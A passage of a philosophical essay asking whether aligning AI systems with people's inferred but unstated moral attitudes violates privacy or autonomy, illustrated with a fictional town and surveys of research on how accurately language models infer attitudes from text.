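# Privacy and autonomy objections to aligning AI with inferred, unavowed moral attitudes

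## What unavowed moral attitudes are and how an AI system could be built on them

To avow a moral attitude is to state it as one's own and so agree to answer for it. An unavowed moral attitude is a view about right and wrong that a person has but does not avow. Some people choose to keep such views private or are afraid to share them, some reject them as faults in themselves, and some have never noticed them. AI systems can increasingly infer these attitudes from conversations, behaviour and public text, and developers could use them to align a system with human morality. Critics can object on grounds of privacy, since people's moral views seem to be theirs to disclose, and on grounds of autonomy, since people seem entitled to decide which attitudes they stand behind in public. If either objection holds, developers may have a reason to rely instead on the norms that people openly avow.

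### A town and its adviser

Suppose all 1,000 adults in a town say that adult children must house their ageing parents, but 300 of them privately disagree. The rule is an avowed norm because residents state it openly and hold one another to it. The town council wants an AI adviser that residents can consult about family matters, and a woman might ask it whether she has to take in her mother. An adviser based on what residents say would tell her that the town expects her to, while one based on what they think would have to take the 300 dissenters into account.

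Ana is one of the 300. She believes that grown children owe their parents care but don't have to take them into their homes. She could say so to her friends without fear, because they wouldn't mind. She still joins in the customary words about duty and keeps her opinion to herself because she considers it her own business. Her dissent is a reserved attitude, one that she accepts as her own and freely leaves unspoken. According to Metapsychology's review of *Concealment and Exposure*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel distinguishes such restraint from dishonesty because a community publicly understands and shares its conventions about what to leave unsaid.

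Chen, who also belongs to the 300, runs a shop and expects to lose customers if he says what he thinks. His attitude is suppressed, since he would speak up right away if he didn't have that fear.

Ben and Dina sincerely accept the rule, but each also holds an attitude they do not profess. Ben sometimes catches himself feeling that old people's wishes count for less than other people's. He considers this a prejudice, is ashamed of it and tries to correct for it, which makes it a disowned attitude. Dina believes that sons and daughters share the duty equally, yet for years, when friends have asked her advice, she has told the daughters to make room and the sons to send money. She has an unnoticed attitude. Psychologists use the term "implicit attitudes" for evaluations that work without a person's awareness.

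Ana and Chen are hard to tell apart from the outside because they say the same words and hold the same opinion. They differ only in why they keep silent about their dissent, and a system could detect the dissent without detecting the reason for the silence.

### Private and public preferences

The best-known account of the gap between what people say and what they think comes from the economist Timur Kuran. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) set out to explain why revolutions such as the Iranian one of 1978–79 surprised even their leaders. He distinguished a person's public preference, the one they convey to others, from their private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot. People engage in what he calls preference falsification when they convey a public preference that differs from their private one.

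Kuran's model places political positions on a scale from 0 to 1. A person with private preference x chooses a public preference y so as to get the most from the sum

V(y) = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|).

R is the reputational benefit of being known to hold y. N is the satisfaction of speaking with integrity, and it shrinks as y moves away from x. Professing the town's rule is 0 and rejecting it is 1. Chen's private preference is 1, but he professes the rule as long as R(0) − R(1) is greater than N(1) − N(0), meaning that the customers and goodwill he keeps by conforming outweigh the discomfort of saying what he does not believe. In the model, R(0) rises with the share of people who publicly support the rule, so the town's unanimity helps keep Chen quiet.

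Ana's case fits less neatly, because Kuran has defined private preference in more than one way. His 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies* defines it as what a person "would express in the absence of social pressures". In a review of the book, the philosopher Loren Lomasky objected that people also disguise their preferences for other reasons, such as to amuse others or to spare a listener. Ana's case supports the objection, because she would go on talking exactly as she does now even without social pressure. By the 1995 definition, she therefore has no hidden preference. Under Kuran's 1989 definition, which uses a secret ballot, she could vote against the rule, and her dissent would count. Developers would have to make the same choice between definitions. A system that estimated what people would say if they felt safe would recover Chen's dissent but not Ana's, while a system that estimated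 how they would vote in secret would recover both.

Ben presents a different difficulty because Kuran tends to treat the private preference as genuine and the public one as a distortion. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reviewing *Private Truths, Public Lies* in The New Republic, found this too simple. He pointed out that some racists are ashamed of their racism, and that what they say in public may be closer to what they think is right. He added that people have preferences about their preferences, like someone who dislikes opera but wishes they liked it. Calling Ben's prejudice his true view and his rejection of it a front would be backwards. Kuran's distinction doesn't apply to Dina at all, because she conceals nothing. In a secret ballot, she would express the same belief in equal duty that she already professes.

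The private view may also not always exist. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, argue that a literally private preference is a modelling idealisation, and that most people who falsify their preferences express one view in one circle and a contrary view in another. They add that sometimes there is no underlying view. A student who drinks heavily because everyone else seems to may have no opinion, hidden or open, on whether students ought to approve of heavy drinking. The example stipulates that the town has 300 settled dissenters, but in a real town some of them would have formed no view until somebody asked. An estimate of what they "really" think would attribute to them an attitude they do not have.

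### What the adviser is to match

Whether any of this affects the adviser depends on its alignment target, which is what its developers want its behaviour to match. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, sets out six possible targets. He defines them mainly for one person with one AI agent, and the right-hand column applies them to the town.

| Target | The system does | What the town's adviser would go by |
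|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the user tells it to do | the literal request |
| Expressed intentions | what the user means it to do | the purpose behind the request |
| Revealed preferences | what the user's behaviour shows they prefer | what residents do, such as who houses a parent and who looks up care homes |
| Ideal (or informed) preferences | what the user would want if rational and informed | an estimate of residents' wishes after correction |
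| Interests | what is objectively best for the user | the health, money and company of the people concerned |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | residents' moral beliefs |

The most developed versions of alignment with revealed preferences rely on behaviour and set expressed opinion aside, so they include unavowed attitudes by design. One difficulty Gabriel raises is that many different goals can explain the same conduct. Chen houses his father, but a man who fully believed in the duty would do the same. Kuran (1990), in *Private and Public Preferences*, makes a similar point about a person who joins a riot against the government. Joining shows that he would rather riot than not, but he may not want a change of government and may only think it dangerous to stay out. Gabriel also warns that a system guided by preferences could act on data that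 reflect entrenched discrimination. Such a system would record Dina's years of advice as a preference for burdening daughters.

Using ideal preferences might filter out Ben's prejudice and Dina's habit, since neither Ben nor Dina would endorse what the data show. But somebody has to design that corrective filter, and Gabriel notes that a person with full information and sound reasoning can still have harmful aims.

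Values, the last target, seem the natural one for a moral norm. Gabriel observes that in practice an AI system would align with people's beliefs about value, whether or not objective values exist. This leaves open whether to count the beliefs people profess or the ones they hold. The choice matters in the town because everyone professes belief in the rule, but their actual beliefs split 700 to 300. Gabriel proposes looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. He denies that inference from large bodies of human data can settle the matter alone, because people may be mistaken in what they do and believe. That is a reason not to copy the 300 uncritically, and equally a reason not to copy what everyone professes.

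A tighter definition of values does not remove the ambiguity. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) adapts a definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which values are criteria that people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. Ana's conviction that care need not mean providing a bedroom can fit this definition whether or not she ever voices it.

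Much alignment research does not define values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, started from four highly cited papers, gathered work from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and closely read the 94 papers that treated values as a central concern. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% named no particular group of people whose values a system should follow.

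The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Two annotators scored each paper, and they agreed about 75% of the time on whether it defined value. Their kappa was 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, though kappa runs low when most answers fall on one side. Three of the four starting papers also have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, which probably tilted the sample towards preferences. Even allowing generously for both problems, most of the sampled papers do not specify what their systems are supposed to match. A team following common practice could therefore build on unavowed attitudes without deciding to.

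An AI system could be built on unavowed attitudes through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method. Raters compare two answers and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward function, a formula that scores answers, to those picks, and then adjust the model until its answers score highly. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), the method treats all feedback uniformly, whether it expresses a deep moral commitment or a surface preference. It also doesn't distinguish avowed attitudes from unavowed ones. If the council recruited residents as anonymous raters, Chen might pick the answer he would never dare to give aloud, and Ben, at the end of a long evening, might pick the one that disregards an old woman's wishes. The data would record only their clicks. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct preferences out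 of their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of values and should not be targets in themselves. On that view, somebody has to infer the value from the click, and if the attitude is unavowed, the person has given no statement to check the inference against.

### Where a wrong could occur

Suppose the council decides that the adviser should reflect what residents think. Developers first collect traces, such as messages to the adviser, posts and records of choices. One trace is a question from Chen about what a care home costs. The next step is inference, which means drawing a conclusion about a person that goes beyond what they stated. From Chen's question and a dozen others, a model estimates that he probably rejects the rule. Developers then pool the estimates into a figure for the whole town, 30 in 100 residents who reject the rule, and drop the names. They use the figure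 to train the adviser to lean less heavily on duty when a resident asks about her mother. Exposure comes last, when somebody learns from the system what residents had not professed. This may happen to the whole town if people notice the softer advice and work out why, or to one person if the developers skip the pooling and tailor answers to each user, and Chen's wife sees what the adviser tells him.

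These steps don't always occur together. A secret ballot on the rule would pool private views without inferring anything about anyone. A personal adviser for Chen could infer his attitudes and act on them without pooling them with anyone else's, and a company could infer the attitudes of all 1,000 residents and then shelve the project. The residents also have different things at stake. Ana may mind the inference most, because it would uncover what she chose to keep to herself. Chen dreads exposure, but he might welcome a published total that showed him he was not alone. Ben would object to the adviser's behaviour, because an adviser that absorbed his prejudice would spread what he is trying to get rid of. Dina might want somebody to tell her about her attitude.

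An objection to knowing an attitude is therefore separate from an objection to acting on it. The company might infer Chen's dissent, store it in a file and never open the file again. If that wrongs him, it does so before any adviser gives advice, and better advice later would not undo the wrong.

Suppose instead that Chen confides his view to a friend, so she has learned it legitimately. At the next town meeting, without naming him, she asks the council to count one more voice against the rule. She hasn't invaded his privacy or exposed him. Chen may still object that it was his decision whether to add his voice, and that he had decided not to.

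## How AI systems infer moral attitudes people have not stated, and how accurately

Chen told his friend his opinion, but an AI system would have to infer it from what he writes and does. The accuracy of that inference matters to both objections. A correct inference reveals to someone else an opinion he had kept back, while a wrong one attributes to him an opinion he does not have. An adviser that pools many such mistakes will not reflect what the town thinks.

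### From traces to an estimate

The inference starts with traces, such as the questions Chen asks the adviser over two months about what a care home costs, whether a home can turn away someone with dementia, and how long the waiting lists are. From these messages the system extracts the observations that he asked about care homes three times and never asked how to adapt a house for an old person. It then concludes that he probably rejects the rule, which his messages don't entail. The conclusion depends on a correlation across a population, in which people who ask such questions reject the rule more often than people who don't. Finally, the system attaches a confidence score, such as 4 out of 5, which rates how likely the conclusion is to be right.

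Developers once had to supply the correlations by fitting a program to data about people whose attitudes they already knew. Large language models pick many of them up from their training text. For *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) asked 376 adults in the United States to rate their agreement with 64 statements about American society. Answers on quite different subjects were sometimes correlated. For example, people who wanted the government to prioritise climate change tended to agree that more guns are bad for society (r = 0.58, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Ma and Powell then told GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, how someone had answered one statement and asked it to predict the answer to another. They did this for every pair of statements and every possible answer. The correlations in the model's predictions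 closely tracked the human ones (r = 0.77), even among statements with little similarity in meaning (r = 0.72), so the model was not merely matching similar wording.

The model did exaggerate the correlations. The human ones ran from −0.65 to 0.76, with most near the middle, while the model's clustered near −1 and 1, so its predictions made people seem more consistent than they are. Such a system would misread someone like Ana, who thinks that children owe their parents care but not a bedroom. It might infer from her talk of care that she accepts the rule, or from her dissent that she rejects all duties to parents.

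A correlation found in one place can also fail to hold in another. Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, point out that logic connects some beliefs, while others go together only through indirect associations or social processes. If the church runs the care homes in Chen's town, the people who ask about them may be the most devout, the opposite of what a system would infer from a correlation learned elsewhere.

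### What an accuracy figure means for one person

Suppose 10% of people hold some attitude, and a classifier (a program that sorts people into groups) is right 80% of the time, both for people who hold it and for people who don't. Among 100 people, 10 hold the attitude, and the classifier flags 8 of them. It also wrongly flags 18 of the 90 who don't hold it. So only 8 of the 26 people it flags, or 31%, hold the attitude.

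Bayes' rule gives the same result in general form. Write H for holding the attitude and F for being flagged. Then

P(H | F) = P(F | H) P(H) / [P(F | H) P(H) + P(F | not H) P(not H)],

which here is 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. The answer depends heavily on P(H), the share of people who hold the attitude to begin with. In the town, where 300 of 1,000 adults reject the rule, the same classifier would flag 240 dissenters and 140 people who accept it, and a flagged resident would be a dissenter with probability 63%. A company could truthfully advertise 80% accuracy in both cases, though in the 10% case about seven in ten of its flags would be wrong.

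More evidence helps, and the odds form of the rule shows by how much. At a base rate of 10%, the odds that a person holds the attitude are 1 to 9. A flag multiplies them by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which gives 4 to 9. A second flag from separate evidence gives 16 to 9 (64%), and a third gives 64 to 9 (88%). This is why a dozen of Chen's messages can reveal much more than one. But the multiplication is valid only if the messages are independent of one another given his attitude. If Chen asked all three of his questions because his father fell in March, they provide little more evidence than one question would, and a system that multiplied the odds for each question would be very confident on little evidence.

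Developers who only need to know how many people hold an attitude can correct for the classifier's errors if they know its error rates. They subtract the 20 flags it would raise if nobody held the attitude from the 26 it raised among 100 people. They then divide by 0.6, the difference between the rates at which it flags people who hold the attitude (0.8) and people who don't (0.2), which gives the true number, 10. This kind of correction can't identify which 8 of the 26 flagged people hold the attitude.

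Calculating the probability that an individual holds an attitude also requires a base rate, which is hard to find when people hide the attitude. Researchers can estimate it with group-level survey techniques. A developer who relied on what residents say in public would put the share of dissenters in the town at zero, and Bayes' rule would then give a zero probability that Chen is a dissenter, whatever he asked.

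### Political alignment from non-political text

Large tests of inference from everyday writing have mostly concerned politics. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 3,511 self-identified Republicans and Democrats on Debate.org. They added 1,992 Reddit users, whom they labelled by activity in a conservative and a Democratic forum, keeping only those whose comments had received more approval than disapproval from other members. They collected up to 100 recent comments from each Reddit user and discarded any from the two forums used for labelling. GPT-4o and a smaller open model, Llama-3.1-8B, then classified the texts by party, with a confidence score from 1 to 5.

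The measure of success is the F1 score. For each party it combines the share of the model's guesses that are right with the share of that party's members whom the model finds, and Lee and colleagues average the two parties' scores. Guessing at random scores 0.5 here and a perfect classifier scores 1. These are GPT-4o's results:

| What the model read | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One non-political text | 0.619 | 0.606 |
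| A user's non-political texts together | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| A user's political texts together | 0.750 | 0.829 |

Combining texts worked best when the method used the model's confidence scores. Taking a majority vote among only the texts on which the model's confidence was highest usually gave the best results. Keeping every text but giving more weight to the confident ones did almost as well. Results for single texts were near chance at the lowest confidence score, but F1 scores were above 0.8 at the highest.

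The words that went with confident predictions included openly political ones, such as "tax" and "abortion", but also "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift". Republicans and Democrats used the word "abortion" about equally often in health debates, so the model must have drawn on how they used it. The model inferred people's party almost as well from Debate.org arguments about religion as from arguments about politics (0.742), but much less well from those about sport, music and fashion. The scores held up when Lee and colleagues used a stricter filter to remove political content that had slipped into the general texts.

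These models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable, so the figures probably understate how well a system could now do the same task. But party alignment is much easier to infer than a particular moral attitude, because American public writing is full of partisan cues and there are only two answers to choose from. Each party may be evenly split on housing a parent, in which case knowing Chen's party would not help. The samples were also evenly divided between the parties. When errors fall equally on both sides of such a sample, an F1 score of 0.8 means the model is right 80% of the time. The classifier in the worked example had the same accuracy, and most of its flags were false for an attitude held by one person in ten.

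### What a month of conversation reveals

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), a much smaller study, looked directly at moral values. The researchers recruited 20 people in their twenties through personal and professional networks to chat for about a month with Day, a chatbot that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Day was told to act like a curious friend, and its instructions did not mention values. On average, each participant sent 159 messages over 24 days, on everyday topics such as boyfriends, exams and chicken recipes.

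Participants also filled in a standard questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It scores 19 values using 57 items, such as how important it is to a person to care for nature, with answers from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). A language model then answered the same questionnaire for each participant, using only the chats.

The model's answers exactly matched the participants' own 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Random guesses on a six-point scale would come within one point a third to half of the time, so the model did better than guessing but was far from reliable. Accuracy varied greatly from value to value. In the table, weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and gives partial credit for near misses.

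| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 46% | 79% | 0.41 |
| Care for one's own group | 48% | 76% | 0.33 |
| Humility | 29% | 59% | 0.48 |
| Tradition | 19% | 54% | 0.15 |
| Conformity to rules | 14% | 57% | 0.12 |
| Face (concern for one's public image) | 19% | 51% | 0.07 |

A dispute about a customary duty to parents is mainly about tradition and conformity to rules, and the model did poorly on both. It also tended to underestimate tradition and overestimate self-direction, the value people place on choosing for themselves. Because these errors run in the same direction for most people, they would not cancel out in an average for the whole town, and the town would look less attached to its custom than it is.

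Several of the errors came from treating silence as indifference. One participant had rated the security and stability of society at 5, but it never came up in his chats, and the model rated it 2 on the ground that he did not think about it. Such a system could wrongly conclude that Ana has no view of the rule, when she keeps quiet about it because she considers her view private.

The model made other errors by giving too much weight to a detail. It rated one man's interest in wealth at 2, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab, while he rated it at 5. It also treated a self-conscious woman's embarrassment as concern about her public image. It gave her a 6 for wanting to avoid being shamed, but she gave herself a 3 and explained that she didn't care much what others thought of her.

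Thirteen of the 20 participants nonetheless finished the study agreeing that AI can understand human values, and five preferred the model's chart of their values to the one from their own questionnaire. Some felt exposed when they saw their casual remarks sorted into a map of their lives, and one said that Day had seemed like a person but had been "taking notes" in the background. Most (70%) were not uneasy about seeing their conversations analysed for the study, but 17 of the 20 worried about companies using the technology to create value profiles. This suggests that they objected less to the analysis than to who might do it and for what purpose. Yun and colleagues add that the chats contained information about people who had never agreed to take part, such as one participant's mother, whose politics came up.

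Some participants changed their descriptions of themselves after reading the model's explanations. The man the model had rated 2 on the security of society decided that the rating was right and that he really didn't think about the matter. A woman who had given herself a 5 for caring about nature accepted that she was doing little for it. Others found that they had misread a question. Some of these participants may have learned something true about themselves. But the model's explanations were fluent and written in the first person, as if the participant were speaking, and Yun and colleagues warn that people may defer to a persuasive machine. So a participant's agreement after reading an explanation is poor evidence that the model was right.

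### When a model follows style instead of value

The kebab could be an isolated mistake. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests more generally whether models mistake superficial preferences for values. In the town, a resident would repeatedly choose between two answers to the woman who asks about her mother. The resident would always pick an informal answer that tells the woman she may say no over a formal one that appeals to duty. These choices would fit a moral view and a taste for informal language equally well. The model would then have to predict the resident's choice when the styles are swapped, so that the formal answer tells the woman she may say no and the informal one appeals to duty.

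The benchmark itself uses values such as justice, honesty and avoiding harm, together with features that human raters judged superficial. Across nine models, predictions followed the value 30% of the time and the superficial feature 70% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Showing the models 40 earlier choices instead of 5 made no real difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Explicitly instructing the models to go by the underlying value raised the rate only to 33%. The models matched options to values accurately when told which values were at stake, so their difficulty lay in working out the value from the choices, which an adviser would have to do with residents' clicks.

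The test was a worst case, as Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge, because value and style overlapped perfectly, and style sometimes does decide what people choose. The volunteers who checked the materials knew which value the user preferred, so there is no human score to compare with the 30%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, a developer who trains a system on people's choices cannot assume that it has learned a moral attitude because it predicts those choices well, since it may have learned which sentences people like.

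### Attitudes absorbed from text

An adviser could also reflect unavowed attitudes without anyone inferring anything about a particular resident. Language models learn by predicting text, and text carries evaluations that no sentence in it states. Word embeddings, a simpler technology, show how this happens. They represent each word as a list of numbers based on which words occur near it in a large body of text, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Hauser and Schwarz (2022) note in *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* that words for women occur with words about family more often than words for men do. A model trained on such text could associate daughters with care at home even if everyone who wrote it said, like Dina, that sons and daughters share the duty equally.

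Text appears to reflect people's implicit attitudes, which work without awareness, better than the attitudes they report. In *Echoes of Culture*, Charlesworth and Cunningham (2024) compared the attitudes of about 100,000 Americans towards 55 topics, such as rich and poor or love and money, with those topics' associations in word embeddings. Associations in contemporary English were strongly related to implicitly measured attitudes but not to explicitly measured ones. The relationship with implicit attitudes held across 200 years of English books and in most of 53 other languages.

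Bhatia and Walasek (2023), in *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, found a similar difference using 95 implicit association tests, which time how quickly people sort things as good or bad. Someone who sorts faster when dogs share a key with pleasant words than when cats do has an implicit preference for dogs. A model based on word embeddings and ratings of words' pleasantness explained 26% of the variation in average results across the tests, but at most 13% for any of 11 kinds of self-report. Of the self-reports, it best predicted what participants believed their culture's attitude to be, so the text may reflect shared associations more than anyone's hidden conviction.

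The method got Ben's prejudice wrong. People in the tests favoured the young over the old, but the model predicted the reverse. Bhatia and Walasek attribute this to having to use phrases to represent a test that showed pictures. The model was generally much better at predicting tests that used words (55% of the variation) than those that used images (12%).

This research is also about averages, and mostly about people in the position of Ben and Dina. Ana and Chen know what they think, so a test of automatic associations does not test what they conceal. Even for Ben and Dina, Hauser and Schwarz point out that beliefs people consciously endorse may shape both how they use language and their implicit associations. An association in text may therefore come from what the people who wrote it openly believed, so a developer could not treat it as a record of attitudes they failed to profess.

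Large language models may also contain information about opinions that does not appear in their answers. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, presented at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang tested how well models could predict the answers of 22 demographic groups to questions on a wide range of topics. They compared the models' outputs with estimates from probes, which are small statistical models that read the numbers inside a network as it processes a question. The probes' estimates matched the distribution of people's real answers 52–66% better than the outputs did. The information formed in the middle of the network, and some of it was lost at the last step, where the model converts its internal numbers into words. When the researchers altered internal features that tracked particular groups, the outputs moved towards or away from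 those groups' opinions.

Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) compared internal probes with model outputs across seven models and six national elections, and found that the probes sometimes predicted people's preferences better. A developer who inspects only an adviser's answers could therefore underestimate what it has learned about the residents' opinions. But Jahanparast and colleagues used people's survey answers as comparison data, so the models were leaving out opinions that people had reported, which is different from detecting opinions they had withheld.

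### Scoring inferences about people who hide

Researchers measure accuracy by checking inferences against a label, and in these studies the labels came from the people being studied. The Debate.org users stated their party, the Reddit users displayed theirs by taking part in partisan forums, and the participants who chatted with Day answered a questionnaire about themselves. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their samples contain people more willing than average to reveal their alignment. They warn that even privacy-conscious users could be vulnerable, but they did not test people who were trying to hide their alignment. How well AI systems infer attitudes that people conceal is largely untested.

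The correct label would be hard to get for each of the four residents. Chen might tell a researcher the truth if he trusted the promise of confidentiality. Ana might decline to answer, which would leave a sample of people more forthcoming than she is. Ben might be too ashamed to report his prejudice. Dina would sincerely answer that sons and daughters share the duty equally, so a system that had correctly detected her habit of burdening daughters would get a worse score. When people have not noticed their own attitudes, a mismatch between the system's inference and the person's answer does not show which is wrong.

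There is reason to expect lower accuracy for people who hide their attitudes, because concealment changes the traces they leave. Chen repeats the customary words about duty and may take care not to ask about care homes. Suppose the classifier in the worked example still flags 20% of people who do not hold the attitude, but catches only 40% of hidden holders instead of 80%. It would then flag 22 people in 100, and only 4 of them (18%) would hold the attitude. If concealment lowered the share of hidden holders it catches to 20%, a flagged person would be no more likely to hold the attitude than anyone else, even though the classifier would still score 80% on people who speak openly.

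People tend to be careful about what they write on the obvious subject and less careful on others. Lee and colleagues got their results from texts about health, science and entertainment, so a person who never mentions a moral issue might still reveal their attitude to it when writing about something else. This is a good reason not to assume that silence protects anyone, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the people in the study had already made their politics public and had little reason to watch what they wrote elsewhere.

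A better test would recruit people who tell researchers, in confidence, about a moral attitude they conceal from those around them. Researchers would give the system only text these people wrote in settings where they conceal the attitude, then compare its accuracy for them with its accuracy for people who hold the same attitude openly. The test could include Chen, but probably not Ana, who would see no reason to tell the researchers either.

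## Whether inferring a moral attitude violates a right to privacy

Suppose a system correctly infers what Ana thinks of the town's rule from her messages to the adviser, and nobody has yet acted on the result or passed it on. Whether the inference has already wronged her depends on what the right to privacy protects, and on whether she gave up that protection when she sent the messages.

### Control and access

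Philosophers disagree about what violates the right to privacy. Mainz (2024), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, describes two main families of theory. On control accounts, someone violates a person's right by depriving her of the relevant kind of control over her personal information. Access accounts often also require that someone actually access the information.

In *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, Munch endorses Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1975 objection to control accounts. If a neighbour invents a device for seeing through walls, Ana can no longer control who looks at her at home, but he does not violate her right to privacy until he points the device at her house. A company that holds Ana's messages and owns a capable language model is in the neighbour's position, because its staff could find out what she thinks of the rule whenever they chose. On a simple control account,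 the company would already have violated her right to privacy and that of everyone else who had ever written to it.

The philosopher Andrei Marmor gives a more modest account, which Rumbold and Wilson (2018) adopt for the sake of exposition in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*. On his view, the right to privacy protects a reasonable measure of control over how people present themselves, including the ability to show different sides of themselves to different people. Ana exercises this control when she offers her neighbours the customary words. Anyone who infers her opinion sees a side of her that she chose not to show them.

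Information that nobody looks at is a problem for access accounts. On the version Munch defends, Ana has privacy about a fact, with respect to another person, as long as that person neither knows nor rationally believes it. If a company's software infers her dissent and stores the result unread, nobody learns anything about her. Similarly, the US National Security Agency did not look at most of the data it collected under PRISM, the surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The philosopher Kevin Macnish concluded that the agency mostly did not violate anyone's right to privacy, though it may have done wrong in other ways. Other philosophers rejected that conclusion.

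Munch's solution is to separate privacy from the right to privacy. Privacy depends on what others know, but the right protects people against certain kinds of inquiry, meaning steps someone takes to learn the answer to a question. Someone can begin an inquiry without finishing it. On this view, licensing a classifier does not affect Ana's right, but running it on her messages to find out what she thinks of the rule could violate that right even if nobody opens the file.

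Munch also extends the account to accidents, using Marmor's example of a man who plays with an X-ray machine and aims it at what he thinks is a bare wall. He isn't trying to find anything out, but he takes a step that could have been part of an inquiry. The extension matters for language models, which can form information about people's opinions internally without any developer asking for it. It also makes the account harder to apply, because training almost any model on people's messages could be part of an inquiry into what they think. And since Munch claims only that every violation involves an inquiry or a step that could have been part of one, the account doesn't distinguish wrongful inquiries from innocent ones, such as a doctor's inquiries into a patient's health.

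### The Inference Principle

According to Mainz, whether the company violates a right to privacy by inferring Ana's moral attitude depends on how it obtained her messages. His Inference Principle states that an agent who obtains information legitimately can make any inference from it without violating anyone's right to privacy.

In his main example, a man called Jones owns a pickup truck and bores his neighbour Tim with technical details about it. Tim, a data scientist, trains an accurate model on public databases and finds that owning this type of truck is a very strong predictor of voting Republican. Jones does not want Tim to know how he votes and has no idea that the truck gives it away. Tim asks the computer anyway, and the inference runs as follows:

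- (α) Jones owns a pickup truck of type X.
- (β) Someone who owns a pickup truck of type X is very likely to vote Republican.
- (γ) So Jones is very likely to vote Republican.

Jones told Tim α, and Tim got β by training the model on data he was entitled to use. Mainz concludes that Tim is also permitted to have γ, even if Jones would prefer otherwise.

Mainz's reasoning resembles Robert Nozick's theory of justice in property. Nozick held that a distribution of goods is just, however unequal, if it arose from a just starting point by just steps, so nobody can judge it without knowing its history. Mainz argues that inferences should be judged the same way. Whether Tim did wrong depends on how he reached his conclusion about Jones, so asking Jones whether he minds cannot settle it. If every step was legitimate, it is hard to see how the inference could have violated Jones's right to privacy.

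Mainz supports this with Thomson's widely shared view that nobody violates a man's right to privacy "by simply knowing something about him". Many philosophers hold more generally that thoughts alone cannot violate rights. On this view, a racist thought violates nobody's rights, though discrimination that results from it may. If Tim's knowing γ does not violate Jones's right, any violation would have to lie in how Tim came to know it.

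The principle concerns only the right to privacy, so a company could still do wrong by using an inference to manipulate voters. It also doesn't cover inferences from information that someone gathered illegitimately, and Mainz is willing to concede that companies gathered much of their data that way. Someone might also ask a woman for certain facts because he knows they will reveal something she would rather hide and doesn't realise she is revealing. Mainz suggests that he obtains the facts by deception, in which case the principle does not apply. The developers of the town's adviser therefore could not appeal to the principle if it asked residents friendly questions about their mothers to find out who rejects the rule. But Mainz does apply the principle to people who disclosed nothing themselves, such as someone whose politics can be inferred from friends' posts. Munch and Mainz discuss that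 situation separately in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*.

### Whether the reasoning works for Ana

Ana's case can be made to meet Mainz's conditions. Over several weeks she asks the adviser how to choose a good carer, how many visits a week are enough, and what to do when her mother refuses help. She has read that the company analyses conversations, and nobody tricks her. The company learned from willing volunteers that people who ask such questions usually reject rules like the town's, and it concludes that Ana probably does too. The Inference Principle implies that the company has not violated her right to privacy.

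The comparison with Nozick cannot establish this by itself. Someone who lawfully buys two cleaning products and mixes them into a poisonous gas in a shared stairwell can't defend himself by showing that he bought them lawfully, because the mixing has to be legitimate too. Similarly, drawing a conclusion about Ana from the legitimate messages is a further step, and she disputes whether that step is legitimate.

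The argument about thoughts would fill this gap if the inference took place in somebody's head, but Tim has a computer make the inference and then reads the output. Mainz regards this as a strength of the example, since even readers who believe that thoughts can violate rights could accept it. But it also means that the argument about thoughts doesn't cover the inference, because running a program on Ana's messages is an act that somebody chooses. Mainz relies on a remark about knowing by Thomson, who described the acts that do violate privacy as "taking certain steps to find out facts". Running the program seems to be such a step.

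Mainz also argues that information is closed under entailment, so a person who waives her right over some information waives it over whatever others infer from it. This is most convincing in another of his examples, in which a man sends a doctor pictures of himself on dialysis and the doctor infers that his kidneys have failed. Ana's questions don't entail that she rejects the rule. The company can infer that she probably rejects it only by adding a correlation about other people, which she did not disclose and may never have heard of. Supplying the questions doesn't seem enough to waive her right over what the company infers by combining them with that correlation.

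The principle could still be true, and it fits much of ordinary life. If a friend noticed Ana hesitate over the customary words and guessed the reason, it would be odd to accuse the friend of violating her rights. But the fact that the company obtained her messages legitimately does not show that it may infer whatever it likes from them.

### Disclosing a fact without waiving what follows from it

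Rumbold and Wilson reject the idea that a person who makes a fact public gives up her privacy over everything it reveals. They begin with Radar, an app that the suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched in 2014. It monitored the public Twitter posts of people its users followed and alerted the users to signs of distress. The people it monitored received no notice and gave no consent. Samaritans said that privacy was not an issue because the posts were public, but after a public outcry it permanently took the app down nine days after the launch.

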